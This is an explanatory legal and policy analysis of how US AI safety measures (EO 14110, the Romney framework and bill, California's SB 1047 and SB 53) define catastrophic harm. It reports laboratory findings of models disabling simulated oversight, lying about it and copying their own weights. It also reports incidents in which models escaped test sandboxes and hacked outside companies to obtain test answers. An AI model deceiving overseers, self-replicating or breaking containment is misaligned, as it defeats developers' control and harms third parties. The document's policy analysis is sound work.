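# How AI safety laws define catastrophe: weapons, cyberattacks and damage thresholds instead of rogue AI

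## The "science fiction" charge and the parts of a legal definition

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States have been writing safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these rules concern catastrophes on the scale of an epidemic or a power grid failure. Other laws already deal, with varying success, with harms such as a chatbot libeling somebody or a hiring program discriminating. The frontier rules have to define catastrophe so that companies know what to test for and courts can decide whether they tested for it.

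The best-known AI catastrophe is one in which a machine escapes human control and attacks people, a scenario much of the public knows from films. Drafters who include it in a bill can expect critics to dismiss the bill as science fiction. Omitting it makes the bill more respectable, but the bill may then miss a real danger.

The charge is older than the bills. In May 2023 Jay Obernolte, a California congressman with a graduate degree in AI, attributed the image of "evil robots with red laser eyes rising to take over the world" to science fiction movies and sensational news. The real risks, Obernolte (2023) wrote in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, were "far more abstract, but still equally concerning". When he led a House task force on AI, he again mentioned robots, this time "out of the Terminator", and said that threats to data privacy kept him awake, according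 to Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He also told a technology conference that "science fictions" had popularized the fear of robots taking over, Fast Company Middle East reported. Four AI researchers, including Lajoie and Sridhar, opened an essay on that spring's warnings of extinction by calling the idea "a well-known Hollywood plotline".

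In 2024 the critics targeted California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* described industry figures as "dismissing those worries as science fiction". Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, complained to KQED that startups would end up hiring lawyers to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), by the bill's author, Scott Wiener, quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren's objection to "hypothetical existential risks". In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley took the bill to be aimed at "rogue AI", a risk he thought "significantly overstated" because people mistake a program that sounds intelligent for one that is.

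These complaints are often made together, but they are different. LeCun thought the event itself absurd. Ng's objection was about evidence, and he wanted lawmakers to regulate the concrete risks of actual applications. A bill that names germ weapons instead of a rogue machine avoids LeCun's objection. It does much less to answer Ng's, since a germ weapon made with an AI's help is also hypothetical until somebody makes one.

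### Misuse and loss of control

Any such law first has to define which models it covers. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that followed SB 1047, uses the size of the training run. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI legislation, a frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general-purpose output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This number is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can usually calculate it before training starts. The legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider that kind of predictability when it recommends updates.

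Misuse is harm that a person causes with the help of an AI model. For example, someone with no laboratory training who wants to release a pathogen might use a model for coaching that only a trained microbiologist could have given before. The model follows instructions, and only the user intends harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is a weaker claim than finding that the models do provide such help. An expert statement from April 2026, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), went further and warned that better AI performance at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

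Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot correct or stop it. For example, a model could copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make it up, onto servers its developer does not run, and keep working there after the developer tries to shut it down. This could happen without anyone acting maliciously and before anyone is hurt, and the absence of injury makes a legal definition harder to draft.

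Bengio and colleagues define "rogue AI" more narrowly than popular usage does. They reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They list three conditions: the system is able to undermine control, it is inclined to do so, and people deploy it where it has the chance. Their evidence came from laboratory tests, in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not yet cause a real loss of control, but their evidence only ran to December 2025.

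In SB 53's findings, California's legislators express concern about catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions", and they give loss of control as one example. But misuse is much easier for a drafter to define than loss of control, since no penal code makes it a crime for an AI to escape from its developer. Misuse resembles things the law has long handled, such as selling explosives to the wrong customer, and "biological weapon" already has a legal meaning.

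Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking skill, had got out of the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain the answers to the test. Cyberattacks are a standard example of misuse, but no one had asked for this one, and the models had got past a barrier that OpenAI had put up to contain them. Fatimah's (2026) news report, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the popular word for loss of control in its headline. By the stricter standard of Bengio and colleagues, the incident probably was not a loss of control, because Hugging Face's staff detected the activity and stopped it. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (PBS, 2026) reports that, days later, Anthropic found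 three break-ins by its own models after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A reporter for Fortune (2026) also made the science fiction comparison, this time about a real event, calling a printout of the 23-page report on the Hugging Face break-in "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

Misuse can also cause loss of control. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should not control such systems.

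Searching a law for the words "loss of control" is a poor way to find out whether the law covers it. Legal definitions mostly list acts, and an act such as "a cyberattack that no human directed" covers much of the rogue AI problem in the language of ordinary crime. The exact wording determines what is left out.

### The five parts of a definition

The details are easier to see in a short example. No legislature has proposed the following clause, but its pieces are typical:

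> "Severe AI risk" means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death of 100 or more people, or to at least $500 million in property damage, by (1) giving a person expert help in making a biological weapon or (2) carrying out a cyberattack that no human directed. The term does not include a risk from information that is already public. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall test it for severe AI risk and publish the results.

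The numbered items are the pathways, and the definition applies only if the model brings about the harm through one of them. Item (1) is plain misuse, and item (2) falls in the overlap. A model that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running fits neither item unless it also attacks someone's computers. A drafter could add evasion of the developer's control as a third pathway. The list could instead end with a catch-all clause, "any other harm of comparable severity", which would cover harms the drafter didn't foresee but leave developers unsure what to test for.

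The next part of the definition is the harm threshold, which is 100 deaths or $500 million. It is clearly meant to exclude small harms, but it can also exclude large ones. In SB 53 the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and the harm must arise "from a single incident". Forty separate break-ins that cost $30 million each would total $1.2 billion and still not qualify, unless a court accepted that they were a single incident. A threshold also measures only injury, death and financial loss. An AI system that is outside anyone's control but has so far done no harm can therefore meet a definition with a threshold only on the basis of a forecast of what it will do next.

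The words "materially contribute" supply the causal link between model and harm. If the clause required the model to *cause* the deaths, item (1) would cover almost nothing, because the poisoner causes the deaths and the model only helps. If any contribution were enough, the clause would cover a model that only corrected the poisoner's spelling. "Materially contribute", which California's legislature also chose for SB 53, sets a standard somewhere between the two, and its exact scope is open to dispute. For example, it would be hard to decide a case in which a plotter took nine steps from textbooks and the one missing step from a model.

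Exclusions narrow a definition. The one in the invented clause reflects a common argument that a developer should not be responsible when its model repeats what any library holds. SB 53 has a similar exclusion for model output that the public could find elsewhere in much the same form without using a foundation model, and it also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A September 2025 analysis from the California State Assembly lists an exemption for risks that would result in lost equity value, which does not appear among the exclusions in the enacted text. Such an exemption would keep a definition from covering a scandal that wipes a billion dollars off a company's shares without hurting anyone.

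The last sentence of the clause contains the legal duty, which here is to test and publish. Under SB 53, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Other laws could attach different consequences to the same words, such as liability for damages or a ban on release. The consequences affect how much vagueness people will accept. A company that only has to publish a document can accept "comparable severity", but it would fight over the phrase if it determined whether the company could release its product.

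### Risks and incidents

The invented clause defines a risk, meaning something that could happen. If a developer found in testing that its model could guide a novice through making a weapon, the definition would apply immediately, even though nobody had been harmed and the model was unreleased. An incident is something that has already happened. Lawmakers need both ideas because they want developers to take precautions beforehand and report incidents afterwards.

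SB 53 has a separate term for each. "Catastrophic risk" is the term behind the frameworks and assessments, and it carries the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. "Critical safety incident" is the term behind the reports. A developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

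- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

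The thresholds in the two definitions are far apart. One injured person is enough to make a loss of control reportable, while the risk that developers must plan for starts at 51. It would be a mistake, then, to read the casualty figure in a law's risk definition as the point at which the law begins to apply. (The statute also uses "incident" in its everyday sense inside the risk definition, in the phrase about a single incident, which does not help.)

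A near miss, an event that did happen and could have ended badly, falls between the two ideas. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses the word "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* draws its figures on AI harms from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Each entry in that database, such as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a passage on why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. California's legislators, by contrast, narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident while amending SB 53, limiting them to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly's analysis. Of the four kinds on the final list, only the one about deception can apply when nobody has suffered any harm. If a model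 slipped out of its developer's control without deceiving anyone, and was caught before it hurt a person, the event would be good evidence of a risk, but the developer would have no critical safety incident to report.

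## Two early federal models: the 2023 executive order and the Romney framework

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, before California's legislature had a frontier AI bill to consider. Most of the order dealt with matters such as privacy, hiring discrimination and the training of federal staff. The part on catastrophe depends on its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications, such as lasers and aircraft electronics.

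### Executive Order 14110

Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that carry a "serious risk" to the country's security, its economy or the health and safety of the public. The order gives three examples of how a model could pose such a risk:

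- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make, obtain or use CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding things from them.

The 2023 executive order listed evasion of human control alongside nuclear weapons and hacking. The words "such as by" introduce the list, so its items are examples, and other abilities that are just as dangerous could also qualify. The definition also covers models whose makers have added safeguards against misuse.

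The third example is ambiguous. "Permitting the evasion" could describe a person using a model to hide something from regulators or a model deceiving its own developer. The drafters probably had the second case in mind, at least in part, because elsewhere the order includes questions for companies about self-replication. Either way, the example depends on what the model can do, and nobody has to be hurt first, unlike in SB 53's rule on reporting a loss of control.

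Three days after the signing, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in CNAS (2023) that all three risks were "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of the abilities in the best models of the time. I.e., a defense specialist did not single out the control example as the fanciful one. (Hacking, at least, has since stopped being speculative.)

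The definition created no obligations by itself, but a later section told the Commerce Department to require developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, meaning tests in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

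The executive order addressed loss of control more than many later texts do, but its reporting duty was weak. The duty covered red-teaming "that the company has conducted", so in this interim period a developer that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report on it. Officials could not order a company to fix a problem or hold back a model.

Whether a developer had to report depended on computing power, not on the three examples. Until the department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It therefore covered harmless models above the threshold but not smaller models that were good at deceiving their overseers.

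In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). It had already sent companies a mandatory survey that January, and the rule would require quarterly notices from anyone planning, within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations. The proposal repeats the three-part definition almost word for word but keeps computing power as the trigger for reporting. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

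The department's legal authority came from a defense supply law, so it had to justify every question in terms of military supply. One reason it gave for asking about self-replication was that the answers would help the government decide whether to invest in the defense industrial base. That is an odd reason to ask about machines escaping control, and the proposal never explains why a model that copies itself would be dangerous.

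President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025) lists it as item (ggg) among 78 revoked actions. The preamble criticizes diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and the document gives no reason specific to AI.

The next White House definition was much narrower. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process that identifies "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies are asked to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. Biological weapons and evasion of control are not criteria for coverage. A presidential memorandum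 issued three days later calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", but only in systems that national security agencies adopt.

### The four senators' framework

Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, listed similar weapons at a September 2023 hearing on advanced technology and national security, held by a Senate subcommittee on which he was the senior Republican. Romney (2023), in *Ranking Member Romney Opening Statement*, spoke of bad actors who might use AI to build biological or chemical weapons or to attack the electric grid, and asked whether the most advanced models should need a license. He also complained that developers do not fully understand how their systems reach their results, which is one of the main reasons people worry about loss of control. But he dwelt on an example of human misuse, saying that with AI there would be "a million people around the world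 that can duplicate the smallpox pathogen", according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*.

On April 16, 2024, Senators Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent a letter and a two-page framework to the senators who were preparing AI legislation. In the letter, printed in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024), they asked for safeguards against "four extreme risks – the development of biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons".

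The framework's requirements address only these four risks. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would require developers to notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, build in safeguards and obtain a license before release. The licensing evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four risks. A low-risk model could get a license for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. For other risks, the oversight body would study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress.

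The senators relied heavily on warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy's laboratories. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but argued that the risk grows when one tool gathers it and explains it to people who can only write simple prompts. They expected AI to make cyberattacks larger, faster and harder to detect. They also wanted rules that would not erode American companies' lead or shut out new firms. They wrote that disinformation, fraud, bias and job losses mattered too, but that other proposals could deal with those.

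The senators gave no reason for leaving out loss of control. Their letter presents Biden's order as a precedent for the narrower list, summarizing it as a text about CBRN and cyber risks and omitting both its example of AI evading human control and its question about self-replication. They may not have been avoiding the subject deliberately, since the letter draws mainly on security agencies, which focus on hostile people, and a machine acting unprompted doesn't fit easily into that work. Romney was willing to discuss existential risk. In June 2024 he regretted that no regulation yet restricted actions that could lead to "existential, or health, or other serious consequences", according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

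The list of four risks also left out radiological weapons, although the letter cites a study in which testers got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, which is a radiological weapon.

The most direct objection came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI welcomed the framework but told Romney's office that a powerful model could cause a catastrophe even when its user meant well. Its examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights elsewhere, or manipulates its human operators. OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to testing for such behavior. MIRI wanted the framework to require these tests during training as well as before release, since a model could misbehave on its own while still inside the company.

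MIRI also admitted that the main difficulty was testing for autonomy. A developer can test for misuse by asking experts which actions are most dangerous and then checking whether a novice can carry them out with the model. Testing for autonomy requires finding out everything the model can do, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. I think this is a better explanation for lawmakers' focus on misuse than any the senators gave, though MIRI concluded instead that research on testing for autonomy should start at once.

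### The bill of December 2024

Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on December 19, 2024, two weeks before he left the Senate. Reed, Moran, King and the Democrat Maggie Hassan joined him. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's official text (2024), and died there when that Congress ended.

The bill closed the dirty bomb gap by adding radiological risks. The framework had not mentioned loss of control, but the bill excludes it from required testing. Under the full text, AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a new Under Secretary of Commerce designs the evaluation that developers must run before release, but "may not require" them to use it to test for anything other than CBRN and cyber risks. A second clause puts the same limit on red-teaming standards. The bill's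 definition of red-teaming is a shortened version of the one in Biden's order. Both mention "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but the bill adds that these must relate to CBRN or cyber risks.

The cyber item still covers part of the rogue AI risk, because a model that is very good at hacking would do badly on the evaluation whether or not a human was directing it. But the evaluation would measure only ability, not whether the model was inclined to attack unasked. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so the government's review would not cover a model that the developer used only internally.

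In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, the senators again explained the bill in terms of terrorists and foreign adversaries. Some supporters described it differently. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as a defense against "misuse and misalignment". The bill does not require a test for misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

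| | Executive Order 14110 | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | In practice, more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | More than 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work |
| Pathways | CBRN weapons, hacking and evasion of control, as examples | CBRN and cyber only |
| Harm threshold | None; "serious risk" | None; "risks to national security" |
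| Causal link | "Lowering the barrier", "enabling", "permitting" | More risk than a person poses without a frontier model |
| Exclusions | None for safeguarded models | Tests for any other risk |
| Duty | Report to the government | Test, report, meet security standards and face a possible ban on release |

### Seriousness without a number

Neither text sets a damage threshold in deaths or dollars. The omission mattered little in the order, which based reporting duties on computing power and required only paperwork. The bill let the Under Secretary prohibit the release of a model that posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks, so the lack of a threshold mattered a great deal there. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison, and breaking any other rule could cost up to $1 million a day.

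The Under Secretary would first have to set a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose two novices in a hundred can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and five can do it with the model's help. The bill would require officials to look for an increase like this, but it does not specify whether three extra novices in a hundred are enough to stop a release. Officials would decide that in scoring rubrics, along with what counts as a sufficient safeguard and which hacking skills endanger national security rather than, for example, a hospital's billing system.

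There is a good argument for leaving this to officials. They can measure what a model adds to a novice's ability, whereas a forecast that a model will kill 50 people is mostly guesswork. The baseline also has the same effect as an exclusion for public information, since it includes whatever a textbook already provides. But a company could not tell from the statute whether its model was legal to release, and a new administration could change the answer by rewriting the rubrics. In their summary, the senators promise a "presumption of approval". The bill has no clause with that wording, but review is optional, any review must end within 90 days, and the model can be released unless the Under Secretary acts to stop it.

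### What reached the states

The order influenced the state bills, and less than a year after its signing it had become known as a text about misuse. In August 2024 Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 by pointing to novel pathogens and to cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he called these "the same types of risks discussed in President Biden's AI executive order". The order also covered evasion of human control, but Wiener, like the four senators, did not mention it. He also cited *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft from NIST, the agency that the order had told to write testing guidelines.

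The order's figure of 10^26 operations also appears in the Romney framework, which credits the order, and later in SB 53. SB 53 makes some deception of a developer reportable. This resembles the order's third example, but the resemblance alone does not prove that California's drafters borrowed from it.

There is much less evidence that the states borrowed from the Romney framework. In his letter, Wiener rejects licensing and government pre-clearance, the core of the senators' plan, as "overly invasive" and says developers should do the testing themselves. Rejecting licensing made the definition harder to write, because without a licensing office to decide case by case which dangers were serious enough, a state bill needed its own measure of seriousness.

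## SB 1047: how California's first bill defined "critical harm"

SB 1047 measured the seriousness of a disaster mostly in dollars. Scott Wiener introduced the bill in the state senate on February 7, 2024 with a damage threshold of $500 million. That threshold was unchanged in the version that reached the governor in September, though much of the wording around it had changed. The legislative tracker LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve versions. The Assembly passed the last one by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 (LegiPlex, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, after a summer of public argument.

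The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed, required a developer to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". While such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything besides training, evaluation and legal compliance. The Romney bill gave a federal official the power to decide which models were too dangerous, whereas in California the developer would have decided first and the attorney general could have sued afterwards. If a violation hurt somebody, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill covered new models only if that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would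 have started at about $10 million.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The table compares three versions of the bill. The February wording comes from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill as Wiener introduced it. The June wording comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing that also gives reasons for many of the changes.

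| | February | June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | "Hazardous capability" | "Critical harm" | "Critical harm" |
| Causal link | Capability "to be used to enable" a harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause otherwise | "Caused or enabled" by the model | "Caused or materially enabled" by the model |
| CBRN weapons | "Mass casualties" | "Mass casualties" | "Mass casualties" |
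| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million | Mass casualties or $500 million, from a model that conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it |
| Crimes by a model | $500 million of damage; the model "autonomously engages" in conduct that would violate the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million; "a serious or violent felony" | Mass casualties or $500 million; "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; a crime requiring at least gross negligence |
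| Catch-all clause | "Other threats" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity |
| Public information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if "otherwise publicly accessible" | Excluded if "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources |

In the February version, "critical harm" was only a cross-reference to the list of harms under "hazardous capability", which was the more important term. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability or coming close to having one. A developer that could rule this out certified so under penalty of perjury and avoided many of the bill's other duties. By June this was called the "limited duty exemption".

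The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out the obvious problem, which is that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and abolished the exemption. All developers of covered models would now have to assess the risks, and the bill would express those risks in terms of one list of harms. (The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered.)

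The change of term made the wording fit both misuse and harm that a model causes by itself, an effect the committee did not discuss. The February definition opened with a capability "to be used to enable" harm, which implies a user, but its third item listed crimes that a model commits on its own. "Caused or enabled" covers both a model that helps a poisoner and one that attacks a power station unprompted.

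The June text also added "mass casualties" to the items on cyberattacks and autonomous crime, which had previously mentioned only monetary damage. Suppose a cyberattack disabled a region's ambulance dispatch for a weekend and 300 people died, while the repairs cost $2 million. From June on, the deaths alone would have met the cyber item. Under the February wording, the attack would have met it only if a court had assigned the deaths a monetary value and counted that as damage. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have had to rely on the catch-all clause.

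### The four harms in the final text

The first item is the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". The $500 million figure does not apply to it, so a dirty bomb that killed nobody but made a port unusable for years, at a cost of several billion dollars, would fall outside this item. A lawyer would have to argue that it belonged under the catch-all clause.

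The enrolled bill defines fifteen terms, including "fine-tuning", "computing cluster" and "person", but it does not define "mass casualties" or give a number for it. "Casualties" usually includes the injured as well as the dead, but the bill does not say whether it does here. A developer would have had to guess whether ten deaths were enough, or fifty, and a judge would have had to decide. The bill was much more exact about the $500 million damage threshold, which was to rise every year from January 2026 with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

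The second item covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the bill defines as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, public health or safety "in the state". A blackout in Texas that did not affect California probably would not qualify, though other items might still cover it. The model must either carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it. The steps for breaking into a particular water utility would meet this standard, but a general explanation of how ransomware spreads would not. Code is harder to classify because a working attack program is not literally a set of instructions to a person, although a court would probably treat it as one.

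SB 1047 counts damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", so it is broader in this respect than SB 53, which requires a single incident. Forty break-ins that each caused $30 million in damage would count under SB 1047 if they hit critical infrastructure and formed a series.

The third item was rewritten the most. It covers acts by a model that would be crimes if a human committed them. In February any violation of the Penal Code, California's main criminal statute, counted if the damage reached $500 million. But most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and it is unclear whether a model has one. The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) therefore compared the model to a human "with the necessary mental state". It also required bodily harm, theft or harm to property. Two weeks later the Assembly committee narrowed the item to serious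 or violent felonies. The final text dropped that limit and covered any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

Suppose a company lets a model manage its customers' accounts, an employee reviews the results once a week, and the model moves $600 million into accounts it has opened for its own purposes. Under the February text, this would count as critical harm if a court accepted that the model was acting "autonomously" despite the weekly review. Under the June text, it probably would not count, because the Penal Code's lists of serious and violent felonies consist mostly of crimes like murder, robbery and arson, and do not include ordinary theft, however large the sum. Under the final text, it would count again, because theft requires intent, the loss of property is large enough, and a weekly review is "limited" oversight.

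"Limited human oversight" is a better test than "autonomously", because it is much easier to establish how closely somebody was watching a system than whether the system was autonomous. But the bill does not specify whose oversight it means. If it means the developer's, the item might apply to a chatbot that helped an arsonist plan a fire, because a chatbot talks to millions of users, its developer reads few of the conversations, and the item also covers "solicitation or aiding and abetting". The item that looks most like a rogue AI clause would then cover a good deal of ordinary misuse.

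The final text also dropped the instruction to assume a guilty state of mind. The test is whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human", without specifying what that human was thinking. If a model deletes a hospital's patient records and people die, a human who did the same thing might be a murderer, a reckless employee or someone who made an honest mistake. Only the first two are criminals in the bill's sense. This item therefore doesn't cover a disaster caused by an ordinary error, with no recklessness or gross negligence, even if the model was out of control at the time.

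### The catch-all clause

The fourth item covers other "grave harms" to public safety or security that are of "comparable severity" to the first three. It is meant for dangers the drafters did not foresee.

The clause covers only harms to public safety and security, so the damage might not qualify if a model set off a bank run that wiped out $10 billion of savings without breaking into any system or committing a crime. But "comparable severity" is a loose standard, because the comparison is partly with "mass casualties", which has no number. A developer deciding whether it could lawfully release a model would have to judge whether a harm was comparably severe without knowing how many casualties count as "mass".

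The change from "threats" to "harms" also matters for loss of control. A model that has copied itself to servers its developer cannot reach, but has not yet hurt anyone, is much easier to describe as a threat to public safety than as a harm. The committee's analysis does not explain this edit separately, and the drafters may only have wanted the clause to match the new term "critical harm". The edit still weakened the one item under which an escape by itself might have counted.

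### "Caused or materially enabled"

The final definition applies only to harms "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or by certain copies and modified versions of it. The word "materially" was added in August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* with the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model until it is dangerous. The developer has not materially enabled the harm if its model was no help and the criminal "could have just as easily made a dangerous model from scratch". Calvin described the amendment as a promise not to override this ordinary rule of injury law.

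Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model, and a criminal group uses a copy to attack the control systems of California's water utilities, doing $700 million of damage. If the model learned to find software flaws during its original training, and the group only had to train it to stop refusing, the model materially enabled the attack. If the group instead built its own hacking tool and used the model only to translate the ransom notes, the damage would be the same, but the model would not have materially enabled it. The bill similarly excludes harm done mainly by other software combined with the model, and harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

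Calvin's test gives developers less protection than it first seems to. Hardly any criminal group can train a frontier model, since the computing power alone costs more than $100 million. So if a model's general ability contributed to an attack, the developer often could not have successfully argued that the attackers would have managed without it. The developer could still have argued that it took reasonable care.

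The bill's rule on modified models also had an odd gap that looks like a drafting slip. It treated a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that. The committee had noted in June that, according to OpenAI, 50 to 100 training examples are enough to start changing how its models behave. The cheaply altered copy in the first version of the story was therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative under the literal text. The attorney general would have had to argue that the original model had materially enabled the harm by making the copy possible, and that argument would probably have succeeded.

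### Information that anyone could find

The exclusion for public information, which SB 53 later adopted in a different form, was added to SB 1047 as a fix. The February text did not need the exclusion because it covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. That test already left out anything a library or search engine made easy, and it was close to the Romney bill's "baseline risk".

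The Assembly committee found a flaw in this test, which compared what a person could do with the model and without it. The committee wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". A few stabbings would not have reached the bill's thresholds anyway, but the logic holds. The comparison makes sense for information such as a recipe, but little sense for a machine that acts by itself. Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had only meant to exclude information that was easy to find elsewhere, such as online. So the committee replaced the general test with an exclusion that applied only to information, and a developer could no longer use the comparison to excuse a robot's attack.

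The committee called its own solution imperfect for two reasons. It thought that advanced AI would in effect inherit the protections the internet has under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Some of the information online might also have come from another advanced AI. The final text addressed the second problem by requiring that the information be accessible from sources "other than a covered model", so a developer could not defend itself by showing that a competitor's frontier model gives the same answer.

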